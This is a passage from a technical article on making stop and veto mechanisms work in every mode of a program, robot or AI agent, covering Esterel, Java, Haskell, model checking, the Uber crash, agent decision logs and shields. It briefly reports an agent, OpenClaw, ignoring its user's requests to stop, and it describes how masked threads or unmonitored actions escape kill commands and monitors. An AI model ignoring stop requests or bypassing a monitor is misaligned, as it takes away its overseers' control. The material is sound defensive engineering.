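| Strong abort | Debit A | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weak abort | Debit A | Credit B, then end | Nothing |
| Suspension | Debit A | Nothing | Credit B |

After the suspension, the program issues the receipt in a fourth instant. The weak abort prevented the loss only because the credit was the next action. If the program had been written to make a log entry in the second instant and credit B in the third, the weak abort would have allowed the log entry but not the credit, and the money would still be missing. A safer Esterel program debits and credits in the same instant, so no signal can arrive between the two actions.

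In Esterel, an abort by default ignores a signal that is present when the program starts, as Columbia University's lecture slides on the language illustrate. Programmers have to add the keyword "immediate" to make the abort respond. If they forget it in one operating mode, a brief stop signal that coincides with a switch into that mode has no effect.

The primer shows how easily such details go wrong, using a program that measures speed by counting centimetres until a one-second signal aborts the count. If a centimetre arrives at the same moment as the signal, a strong abort with default settings loses that centimetre. A weak abort counts it in the second that is ending, and a counter that responds immediately counts it in the second that is starting. Making both corrections counts it twice. The same mistake in a payment system would lose payments or make them twice.

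### A transfer stopped halfway

On an ordinary computer, transferring money between accounts takes time, so a stop command can arrive after the debit but before the credit. The designer can make the program end at once, finish the transfer first, or undo the debit.

| | Account A | Account B | Total | What the stop waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 500 | 200 | 700 | |
| Immediate termination | 400 | 200 | 600 | Nothing |
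| Delayed termination | 400 | 300 | 700 | The credit to B |
| Rollback | 500 | 200 | 700 | The restoration of A |

Immediate termination is the fastest way to interrupt the program, but the only one that leaves the wrong total. Running the program again doesn't help, because it would start with another debit and leave 300 in each account, with the total still 100 short.

Delayed termination keeps the accounts consistent, but it also completes the transfer. That is fine if someone stopped the program to install an update. If they stopped it because account B belongs to a fraudster, the stop fails as a veto, since the fraudster still receives the money even though the transfer was only half done when the stop arrived.

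Rollback blocks the transfer and keeps the total right, so it is the best of the three where it is possible, but it takes more preparation. The program has to record A's old balance before it debits anything, and the repair has to work even if it is interrupted and run again. "Set A to 500" is safe to repeat, but "add 100 to A" would leave 600 if it ran twice. Other programs also must not change A in the meantime. If one withdrew 50 after the debit, setting A back to 500 would erase the withdrawal.

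*Preemptible Atomic Regions for Real-time Java* describes a transactional design. A programmer declares a group of steps atomic, which protects it from interference by other threads (strands of execution that share a program's data). An urgent task can still interrupt the group, in which case the system undoes the steps done so far and retries the whole group later. The system can undo changes only to data it controls, so it could not take back a receipt the program had already emailed.

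### Why Java gave up its stop method

Java once let one thread kill another at any point with the method Thread.stop. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains why Java's developers judged this inherently unsafe. Threads use locks to prevent other threads from accessing data while they change it. Thread.stop raised an error called ThreadDeath wherever the target thread happened to be, and as the error passed up through the program, the thread released all its locks, even if it was still changing the data.

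In the transfer, the thread would lock both accounts, debit A and die, which would release the locks. The next thread would read balances of 400 and 200, with no sign that the transfer was incomplete. ThreadDeath killed threads silently, so the damage could surface hours or days later. Keeping the accounts locked would not have been much better, because every other thread that needed them would have waited forever.

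A programmer could in theory catch the error and repair the accounts. But ThreadDeath could occur at almost any line, so the programmer would have to check every piece of code that used a lock. A second ThreadDeath could also occur during the repair.

OpenJDK recommends cooperative cancellation. To stop a thread, other code changes a shared variable, which the thread checks regularly so that it can finish in an orderly way. If the thread is waiting for something, such as input, a call to Thread.interrupt wakes it. This works only if all the code cooperates. A method that catches the interruption but can't handle it has to raise it again, and a single library method that fails to do so can cause the stop request to be lost.

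OpenJDK offers only special tricks for stopping a waiting thread that ignores Thread.interrupt, such as closing the network connection it is waiting on. Thread.stop would not have worked on such a thread either, but it could stop a thread that was computing and never checked the variable. Java programmers have since lost that ability. The developers deprecated Thread.stop in 1998, according to Alan Bateman's *Release Note*, and disabled it in version 20. Bateman's *Remove Thread.stop* deleted it from version 26.

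Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw were requests for cooperative cancellation, but the agent did not stop. Ending the program on the Mac mini was forced cancellation, which works even when a program ignores such requests but may stop it partway through any operation.

### Masking in Haskell

The designers of Haskell, by contrast, kept forced cancellation. Most Haskell code computes values without changing anything outside itself, so a thread can abandon it at any point without harm. Such code also can't check a shared variable for a request to stop. In *Asynchronous Exceptions in Haskell*, Marlow, Peyton Jones and colleagues (2001) therefore concluded that forced cancellation was both safe and necessary for this code. The small part of a program that does change shared data needed an extra safeguard.

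To update a shared value, a Haskell thread typically takes it out of a box, works out a new value and puts that back. If an interrupt kills the thread in between, the box stays empty and every other thread that needs the value waits forever. An error handler can put the old value back, but not if the interrupt arrives after the thread has emptied the box and before it has set up the handler. If the thread sets up the handler first, the interrupt can arrive before the thread has emptied the box, and the handler then gets stuck trying to put a value into a full box.

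Marlow and colleagues closed both gaps by letting a thread mask interrupts throughout a delimited section of code. Within that section, the thread can unmask them for a long calculation, as long as a handler is in place to restore the old value. The transfer would take both balances, debit A, credit B and put the balances back, all with interrupts masked. A stop that arrived after the debit would wait for the credit, which is delayed termination.

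Masking has one exception. A thread waiting for a box to fill can still be interrupted, because it could wait indefinitely and is not yet responsible for the box. Once it has the value, the mask blocks interrupts again.

The original design was flawed because a function called while interrupts were masked could unmask them without its caller's knowledge. A library routine used between the debit and the credit could thus allow an interrupt at that point. Marlow later replaced the mechanism with one that restores the previous setting, so a routine called with interrupts masked leaves them masked.

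Masking protects the accounts by letting the program control when it can be stopped, but a faulty or hostile program can use the same power to avoid being stopped. Marlow and colleagues left the killing of "rogue threads" out of their design because such threads could use its mechanisms to ignore interrupts. A report filed under *killThread documentation* for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, gives a short example in which a thread loops forever with interrupts masked and the command to kill it never succeeds. The person who filed the report was not surprised, and suggested only that the manual describe the command as one that "attempts to" terminate a thread.

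Haskell also has a stronger mask, which blocks interruptions even while a thread is waiting. Hackage's *Control Monad Interface Mask* warns that a thread that gets stuck under it will be "unresponsive and unkillable". New threads inherit their parent's mask, so a thread that is hard to stop can start others that are also hard to stop.

### A limit on postponement

The usual remedy is to let a program postpone a stop for a limited time, with something outside the program enforcing the limit. The idea is nearly as old as the interrupt. In a history of interrupts, Smotherman (2017) describes Christopher Strachey's 1959 plan for a supervising program, the Director, that could limit how long other programs ran. Engineers now call such a mechanism a watchdog timer. On the Atlas computer, built in Manchester soon afterwards, the short routines that responded to interrupts ran without interruption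 but had to keep within a time limit. Longer jobs had no time limit and could be interrupted.

Modern Unix-like operating systems provide one signal, SIGTERM, to request that a program stop and another, SIGKILL, to force it to. A program can catch SIGTERM and finish its work before exiting, or ignore it, but it cannot catch or ignore SIGKILL. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, by default sends SIGTERM, waits 30 seconds and then sends SIGKILL to anything still running.

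The limit has to be longer than the longest stretch of work that should be protected, but short enough that the forced stop still comes before any harm. Suppose the debit and credit together take at most 0.2 seconds, a forced stop takes 0.1 seconds, and a runaway program would start doing damage 5 seconds after someone tries to stop it. Any limit between 0.2 and 4.9 seconds would work. If crediting B means waiting 10 seconds for another bank, no limit works, so the programmer has to either break the transfer into shorter stages and make it safe to stop after each one, or rely on rollback. There is often much less time to stop a moving machine, such as the cart rolling towards a wall.

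The program must not be able to extend the limit or switch off the timer, or it would regain the control that the timer took away. *A Real-Time Linux* describes a design that takes this kind of control away from an entire operating system. Linux normally disables the computer's interrupts during delicate operations, which could delay an urgent task. The designers rewrote the routines Linux uses for this, so that Linux postpones only the interrupts meant for itself. The real-time layer underneath still receives every interrupt and can act on it at once.

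A forced stop at the end of the time limit still terminates the program immediately and can leave the accounts 100 units short. Before the debit, the program therefore has to save the old balances to disk, where they will remain after it is terminated. Whatever program starts next has to check for an unfinished transfer before it accesses either account.

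## How can one check that the stop works in every mode?

A forgotten keyword in Esterel or an inherited mask in Haskill can make a stop fail in one mode while it works in the others, so one successful test proves little. It is better to start by reading the design. Its control flow is auditable if a reader can tell which component is acting, when control passes to another, and whether the stop is reachable from everywhere. How hard this is to tell depends largely on how the designers organised the modes.

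### Four ways to organise the modes

A finite state machine has states and transitions between them. For the warehouse robot, each mode is a state, and one transition might be "when the battery is low, go from automatic driving to docking". In a flat machine, which doesn't group its states, the stop needs its own transition from every mode. A missing transition is easy to overlook because the diagram shows only the ones that exist. If any of 20 modes can follow any other, the reader has to find 20 stop transitions among 380 others. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the drone flight software PX4 as an example of a system whose state machine can become complex even with few states.

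Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, added an emergency shutdown to a robot that picks up and delivers cubes. In the flat state machine, the shutdown needed a transition from every other state. The robot could also interrupt its task to recharge, and the code of each state determined whether shutdown or recharging came first if both were needed. A programmer would have to edit every state to change that order. A mistake in one edit could make the robot go to recharge during an emergency, but only from that state.

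In a hierarchical state machine, states can contain other states. The designer can draw a box called "operating" around the robot's modes and add one transition from the box to "stopped". That transition applies to every mode inside the box, including any added later. Anyone checking the design still has to confirm that no mode lies outside the box and that no mode inside it has its own response to the stop signal. In UML, a widely used modelling language, the inner response would take priority over the outer one.

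A machine with nested boxes can be expanded into a flat machine that behaves the same way. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *Modular Decomposition of Hierarchical Finite State Machines*, worked out how to do the reverse and find the groups of states in a flat machine that could become boxes. That could help an engineer who has inherited a large flat machine make its stop easier to check.

A behaviour tree is a branching arrangement of checks and actions that the robot works through from the top, usually many times a second. Each pass is a tick. Every check or action returns Success, Failure or Running to the node above it, and that node determines what comes next. A Fallback node, for instance, tries its branches from left to right until one returns Success or Running. The warehouse robot could have a Fallback node at the root with these branches:

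1. If there is an emergency, cut the motors.
2. If the battery is low, dock.
3. Otherwise, move shelves.

Each tick starts at the root, so the robot checks for an emergency before anything else, whatever it was doing a moment earlier. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) compares a transition in a state machine to a Goto statement, which jumps to another part of a program and continues from there. A branch of a behavior tree is more like a function call, which returns control to its caller. Control keeps returning to the root, so one emergency check there covers every mode.

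Iovino and colleagues added the shutdown to their tree with one new branch on the left, and they could change its priority by swapping branches. The advantage was small for such a simple robot, since adding the recharging rule took eight changes to the diagram in either structure. With 20 states, however, the flat machine would need 24 changes, while the tree would still need eight.

A guard at the root can still fail in several ways. If "cut the motors" returns Failure because the contactor has stuck, the Fallback node moves to the next branch, and the robot resumes work during an emergency. Some trees use nodes with memory, which skip branches that have already finished, so a guard under such a node may run only once. Other trees have no Running status and let each action finish before checking anything else. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* advises running the ticks in parallel with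 the actions, so that a slow action can't delay the checks.

Operators also find it harder to predict what a tree will do next. A state machine's current state shows what may follow, but in a tree, as Iovino and colleagues point out, control can jump to any branch at the next tick, so operators need more training.

Layered suppression, as in Brooks's robots, is the hardest of these structures to audit, because any module may have a wire that blocks another module. If the layers have a strict order of priority, an engineer can rewrite them as a Fallback node with the most urgent layer on the left.

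| Structure | Where the stop is | What the reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat state machine | In every mode | That no mode lacks the transition |
| Hierarchical state machine | On the enclosing state | That every mode is inside, with no response of its own |
| Behaviour tree | In a guard near the root | That every tick reaches the guard, and that a failed stop doesn't lead to the next branch |
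| Layered suppression | Wherever its wires run | Every wire that could block it |

### What the modularity results prove

A large design is easier to check if one part can change without affecting the rest. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2022) defines this property exactly for controllers that choose each action from the current situation alone. These controllers include behaviour trees without memory, but not state machines in general.

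Such a controller can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are actions and checks. The value each node returns determines which arrow the controller follows next. When no arrow matches that value, the controller carries out the action at that node. A module is a group of nodes that all arrows from outside enter at the same node. Where control goes after the module depends only on the value returned, not on which node in the module returned it.

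Biggar and colleagues prove that every such graph breaks down into modules in exactly one standard way, and that a computer can find the modules quickly. They also define essential complexity, which measures the most tangled part left after this breakdown. Its minimum is 1, which it reaches exactly when the controller is equivalent to a behaviour tree, provided that trees can have return values besides Success and Failure.

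Their main theorem is that replacing a module has no wider effects than replacing a single action. Suppose engineers have proved that the robot always obeys its stop, and someone then rewrites the docking module. The proof still holds if the new module returns the same values in the same situations and guarantees everything the old one did, so the engineers need to check only the new module. The theorem doesn't establish that the original design was safe, and it relies on an accurate description of what each action does.

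### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

To have a computer check a design, engineers first have to write the requirement unambiguously. "Whenever a veto is raised, no action takes effect from the next step on" becomes

□(veto → ○□¬act)

This rule is written in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of steps. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. □*p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step, and ○*p* means that *p* is true at the next step. The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". *veto* is true when the monitor raises a veto, and *act* is true when a command from the controller takes effect. The outer □ applies the rule at every step of the run, so it covers all modes without naming any.

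| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto raised | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Action takes effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

This run satisfies the formula. An action at step 4 would violate it, even though the veto signal is gone by then, because the inner □ makes the stop permanent. The action at step 2 is allowed, so the length of a step matters. A robot's step might last a twentieth of a second, but if a software agent's step is a whole command, that step could delete a folder.

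Most machines need to restart eventually, and the formula □(veto → ○(¬act W reset)) permits that. The operator W, "weak until", means that after a veto no action takes effect until someone resets the machine, even if nobody ever does.

A robot that never moves satisfies both formulas, so engineers add a requirement that it get something done. They write this with ◇, which means "now or at some later step".

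### Finding a missing transition

Suppose a simpler robot has three modes and a stopped state, and follows the rules below. If no rule applies, it stays in its current mode.

| Current mode | If a veto is raised | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Go to stopped | Go to manual if someone takes the joystick, or to docking if the battery is low |
| Manual | Go to stopped | Go to automatic when the joystick is released |
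| Docking | | Go to automatic when charged |
| Stopped | Stay stopped | Stay stopped |

A model checker is a program that explores every situation a design can reach. To check this requirement, it must track the current mode and whether a veto came at an earlier step, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 combinations. Three of them break the requirement because a veto came earlier and the robot is still in automatic, manual or docking mode.

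The checker starts in automatic mode with no earlier veto. In one step it can reach manual mode or docking with no veto, or the stopped state after one, and all of these are fine. It then tries each event from each new combination. When it raises a veto during docking, no rule applies, so the robot stays in docking mode and keeps acting. The checker prints the path as a counterexample:

1. The robot is in automatic mode and its battery runs low.
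2. The robot is docking and a veto is raised.
3. The robot is still docking.

Once the designer fills in the empty cell, the checker can reach only four combinations, and none of them is bad. No event leads from these four to a fifth, so the requirement holds for runs of any length.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. If the robot spends 2 per cent of its time docking and testers press the stop button at 50 random moments, there is a 36 per cent chance that they never press it during docking.

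Model checking is difficult because each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of combinations to check, so 20 of them can multiply it by about a million. Expanding a hierarchical machine into a flat one can also make it exponentially larger. *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines* (2001) showed that a checker can avoid this expansion by working on the hierarchical machine directly. For linear-time requirements, like the ones above, the work then grows only polynomially with the size of that machine.

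Biggar and colleagues used a checker on a design for a solar-powered drone that had to photograph a target. The drone had to be on the ground whenever its battery was empty, and either on the ground or at high altitude in a storm. Their initial design checked the weather and then the battery. The checker found a case with wind and a low battery in which the drone climbed to avoid the weather and ran out of power in the air. When they moved the battery check to the front, the checker found that a drone that landed with a low battery never took off again, so it never took its photograph. Their third version passed. Each check in the original design was sensible by itself, but only one can come first, and a design with a veto should put the veto first.

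The checker's result applies to the model, which may differ from the program on the robot. Serbinowska and colleagues reduce this risk by generating both the model and the running code from one description of the tree. They include the monitor and the tree's response to it, because a correct warning doesn't prevent anything unless the tree acts on it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had left the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. According to the crash report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that system switched off whenever Uber's software took over from the human driver.

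Selecting a mode disconnected a stop, although Uber and Volvo had reasons for this design. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for ranking two braking commands.

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, to prevent violent braking at false alarms. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

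After that second, preventing the collision still required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes took hold instantly. Real brakes need a fraction of a second, so the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. Volvo simulated its own system with 20 variations of her movements, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

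Nation Thailand reports that the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted. Her phone was streaming a television show. The disabled braking was not the official cause, but it mattered because the Volvo system might have prevented the death despite her inattention.

Someone who read only one company's design could have missed the gap in emergency braking, because Volvo's design included emergency braking and Uber's included a procedure for emergencies. Listing what could brake the car hard in each mode makes the gap obvious.

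| | Person driving | Uber's software driving |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Yes | No |
| Uber's emergency braking | No | After one second, and only if it could prevent the collision |

A model checker could have found the gap too, but the engineers already knew the Volvo system was off because they had arranged it. They needed a rule that no mode may go into service without a working stop. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, worked with Volvo on a rule for which braking command takes priority, and kept the Volvo system on in both modes. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in needless hard braking in tests at up to 25 mph.

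### Records of each decision

Once an agent is in service, its operators can check the stop by recording every decision the monitor makes. A useful record includes the proposed action, the rule that applied, the policy version in force, and the outcome. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether a harmful action got past a rule or happened before the rule was written.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes such records for software agents. Each record includes a hash of the action (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), the policy version, a hash of the system's state, the decision and the time. An investigator can rerun the decision with the same inputs and should get the same answer, or try a stricter policy to see whether it would have blocked the action. This works only if the state itself has also been kept, because it can't be reconstructed from its hash.

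Each record also contains the previous record's hash, so changing an old record breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute every hash, so the operators should store a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. Writing a record typically took 0.7 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation.

A monitor's log can't include actions that never reached the monitor. In Faramesh, the tools are supposed to reject any action without a signed permit. Fatmi, who works for the company behind the system, reported 99.93 per cent coverage in normal operation, attributing the rest to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked means 100 per cent, so each exception needs an explanation. Operators can look for actions that bypassed the monitor by comparing its log with the tools' own logs. If a mail server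 sent 1,000 messages and the monitor approved 998, at least two bypassed it.

Some logs will be incomplete. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes records that, even with part of the evidence missing, let investigators work out limits on what the agent did. Tallam acknowledges that the argument for this property is informal.

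If a machine has several modes, the log should also record which mode it is in. Suppose the warehouse robot's log shows 40 stops in 8,000 hours of automatic driving and none in 1,000 hours of docking. At the same rate, docking should have produced about five stops, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.7 per cent. Docking may be safer, or the stop may not work in that mode. Pressing the button while the robot docks would show whether the stop works there.

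### Testing a stop that nobody uses

A stop that goes unused for years can break without anyone noticing. People notice a failed motor the next time they use the robot, but a welded contactor shows no sign of failure until someone triggers the stop. The remedy is a proof test, in which someone triggers the stop on purpose at regular intervals and repairs whatever has failed.

Let λ be the rate at which undetected failures occur, and *T* the time between tests. Shortly after a test the stop almost certainly works. After a time *t*, the chance that it has failed is about λ*t*, which rises to λ*T* just before the next test. The average over the whole interval is half of that:

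average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, *T* is 8,760 hours and the average chance that the stop has failed is about 0.9 per cent. The chance is twice as high on the day before the test. The approximation holds only while λ*T* is small, and it assumes that every test finds every fault and that repairs take no time.

| Time between tests | Average probability that the stop fails when needed |
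|---|---|
| One month | 0.07% |
| One year | 0.9% |
| Five years | 4.4% |

With two contactors in series, the average probability that both have failed is (λ*T*)²/3 if they fail independently and are tested on the same day. For the yearly test, that is about one in ten thousand. This is a third higher than the product of the two separate averages, because each contactor's probability of having failed peaks at the same time, just before the test. Testing them six months apart lowers the average.

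Incomplete tests are a bigger problem than infrequent ones. Suppose the yearly test can reveal only 90 per cent of the possible failures, perhaps because the technician always presses the button while the robot is parked. The other 10 per cent can stay hidden for the robot's entire life. Over 20 years, the average probability of failure becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 17.5, or about 2.5 per cent. More than two thirds of that comes from faults the test cannot reveal, so testing monthly would help much less than testing the stop while the robot is moving.

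The formula suits parts that wear out or break at random. Software doesn't wear out, but a single update can disable a stop that worked the day before, so engineers should test the stop after every change. The warehouse robot has four modes and three stop conditions, which makes twelve tests. Even if its shared stop has only three links, the engineers should run all twelve, because the tests can show whether the stop is really independent of the modes.

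## What can a veto enforce, and what can it not?

A stop that works in every mode can still enforce only some kinds of rules. An emergency button can keep the warehouse robot from hitting someone, but it can't make the robot deliver a shelf. The rules a monitor can enforce depend on what it can do to an action, which events it can prevent, and what it can observe.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never drives with its load tipped". Any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "every order eventually reaches the packing desk". No unfinished run breaks this rule, because the robot could still deliver the order later.

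"The robot never plays music" is a safety property and "the robot eventually calls an ambulance" is a liveness property, so the terms have little to do with danger. Adding a ten-minute deadline turns the second rule into a safety property, because a robot that hasn't called by then has permanently broken the rule.

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program step by step and end it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

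1. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the rule must allow it to judge that run without comparing it with others.
2. The monitor doesn't know what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any step. It therefore can't let an unacceptable run continue in the hope that later steps will make it acceptable.
3. If the monitor is going to reject a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

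Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every run it forbids has a finite beginning that already breaks the rule. A monitor for "every order eventually reaches the packing desk" would never have grounds to halt the robot, because the order could still arrive later, and halting the robot would ensure that it never did.

Schneider described such monitors as security automata, which are state machines that run alongside the program. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the "no file read" state and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the automaton terminates the program if it tries to send a message. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same kind of rule to a language-model agent, rejecting certain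 tool calls unless the agent has already called the tool that checks the user's identity.

A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing, so it can't prevent the violation. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program stops the count and the monitor can enforce the rule, though this doesn't help the person waiting.

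### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. In *Edit Automata*, Walker, Bauer and Ligatti (2003) studied monitors that can suppress, or veto, an action without ending the program and can also insert actions of their own.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. This isn't a safety property, since an agent that has paid could always confirm later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment back until the agent issues the confirmation, then inserting the payment before the confirmation. If the agent never confirms, no payment goes out.

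Ray proves that a monitor can't enforce this rule if it must decide on each action immediately and can't reverse its decision. If the monitor allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm and so obey the rule. Ray requires a monitor to leave such agents alone, because otherwise a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing every safety property. Under this requirement, letting the monitor substitute a different action doesn't allow it to enforce any more rules.

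Holding back an action also works only if the agent can continue without its result. For example, if the confirmation has to quote the payment's reference number, the agent will wait for a number that doesn't exist yet.

An inserted action causes less trouble when it only asks the user a question. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an edit automaton for agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The automaton inserts a request for the user's consent before a high-risk operation, even if the agent tries to approve the operation itself.

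### Events that nobody can block

Schneider's clock is one of many things that a monitor can observe but not stop. The control theorists Ramadge and Wonham built a theory around this distinction. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) describes a supervisor that watches events as they occur and can disable some of them, but can't force any to happen. For instance, it can prevent a machine from starting but not from breaking down. Events that the supervisor can disable are called controllable, and the rest are called uncontrollable.

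Let *L* be the set of all event sequences the machine can produce, and *K* the set of sequences its owners want to permit. *K̄* contains every sequence in *K* and every beginning of one, and Σ<sub>u</sub> is the set of uncontrollable events. *K* is controllable if

*K̄*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*

The left side contains the sequences that can happen when one uncontrollable event follows a permitted sequence. The condition requires these sequences to be permitted too, so no uncontrollable event may lead out of the permitted behaviour. Ramadge and Wonham prove that, for any nonempty *K* that contains every beginning of each of its sequences, some supervisor can confine the machine to exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable.

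Suppose the warehouse robot picks up a tall load and then takes either a level aisle or a ramp. The rule is that the load must never tip, but it may tip on the ramp. A supervisor can disable "pick up", "aisle" and "ramp", but not "tip".

| Events so far | Obeys the rule | Load could tip next | Supervisor can permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pick up | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pick up, aisle | Yes | No | Yes |
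| Pick up, ramp | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pick up, ramp, tip | No | | No |

The four sequences that obey the rule are not a controllable set, because they include "pick up, ramp", which "tip" can follow. Nobody can disable "tip", so the designer has to remove "pick up, ramp". The remaining three sequences form a controllable set. The supervisor therefore blocks the ramp while the robot carries a tall load, one step before it could tip. The Simplex decision module does the same for continuous motion when it takes control of a cart that still has room to brake.

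Sometimes the designer has to place the veto even earlier. If a gust of wind could push the loaded robot onto the ramp, entering the ramp would be uncontrollable too, and the supervisor would have to forbid picking up tall loads. If the robot started with a tall load already on board, no supervisor could enforce the rule.

Removing sequences in this way always leads to a single best answer, the largest controllable set within the desired behaviour, because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding this set. The supervisor that enforces it restricts the machine as little as possible. The time needed to compute this set grows polynomially with the number of states but, as in model checking, that number can grow exponentially with the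 size of the system.

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's doors. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave its room first, and then shuts the other one in.

### Two vetoes that leave no permitted move

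Monitors that only halt a program combine easily. Schneider showed that if several of them run together, the program obeys all their rules. Different teams can therefore write and maintain separate rules, but the combined rules may leave the program unable to finish its work.

Suppose an agent has to back up a database and install an update. One team forbids the update until there is a backup, in case the update goes wrong. Another team forbids backups until the update is installed, because the old version's backup tool corrupts files. The agent can complete both tasks under either rule alone, but with both rules in force it can do neither, so testing each rule separately won't reveal the conflict.

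Ramadge and Wonham's nonblocking requirement excludes this. Some sequences count as completed tasks, and a system is nonblocking if every sequence it can produce is the beginning of a completed task. Two nonblocking supervisors can block when they run together, as the two teams' rules do. To prevent this, a designer has to check that the two sets of permitted tasks, *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub>, don't conflict, which means that any sequence that could begin a task in *K*<sub>1</sub> and a task in *K*<sub>2</sub> could also begin a task that is in both. In the example, the empty sequence could begin a task under either rule, but the rules have no permitted task in common.

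A nonblocking supervisor guarantees only that the agent can still finish its task. The agent may never take the permitted steps that would finish it, and a supervisor that can't force events can't make it take them.

### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns which actions earn more. It may have to crash many times before it learns that crashing is bad. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a monitor called a shield between the agent and its environment, so that the agent can learn without breaking the rules. Engineers compute the shield before training starts:

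1. They write the rule in temporal logic, the notation used for model checking, and a program translates it into a state machine that tracks whether a run has broken the rule.
2. They write a rough model of the environment that covers everything that might happen after each action.
3. A program combines the two into a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken.
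4. The program finds every position from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these positions.

One example is a water tank that must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. Between one and two litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to one litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add six litres and bring a tank at 94 to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, since closing it at three could drain the tank.

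The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it acts after, it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which makes it an override. The designer can then train the agent with either a penalty for its unsafe choice or the reward that the safe action earned. With the reward, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, because it isn't penalized for choosing them. The penalty discourages unsafe choices but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

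Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. A car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In an Atari submarine game, the shielded agent obeyed the rules on surfacing and scored about as well as the unshielded one. Shielded agents also learned faster in the driving and water-tank tests. In one of two tests with a robot on a grid, however, most shielded versions settled on a longer route than necessary. The only one to find the best route ranked three preferred actions at each step and was not penalized for unsafe ones.

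The shield's guarantee covers only environments that fit its model. If the tank ever fills faster than the model allows, the shield has no requirement left to meet and permits every action from then on. A shield built this way therefore fails open when its model turns out to be wrong. To make it fail closed, a designer would have to add a response to that case, such as shutting the valve and calling someone.

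Researchers have since tried to rely less on a model written in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model as a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each outcome of each action.

A classical shield blocks any action that might ever lead to harm, however unlikely, which may rule out most actions in a world with some risk everywhere. Permitting any behaviour whose total risk stays below a limit would be more practical. However, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with any agent that already respects it.

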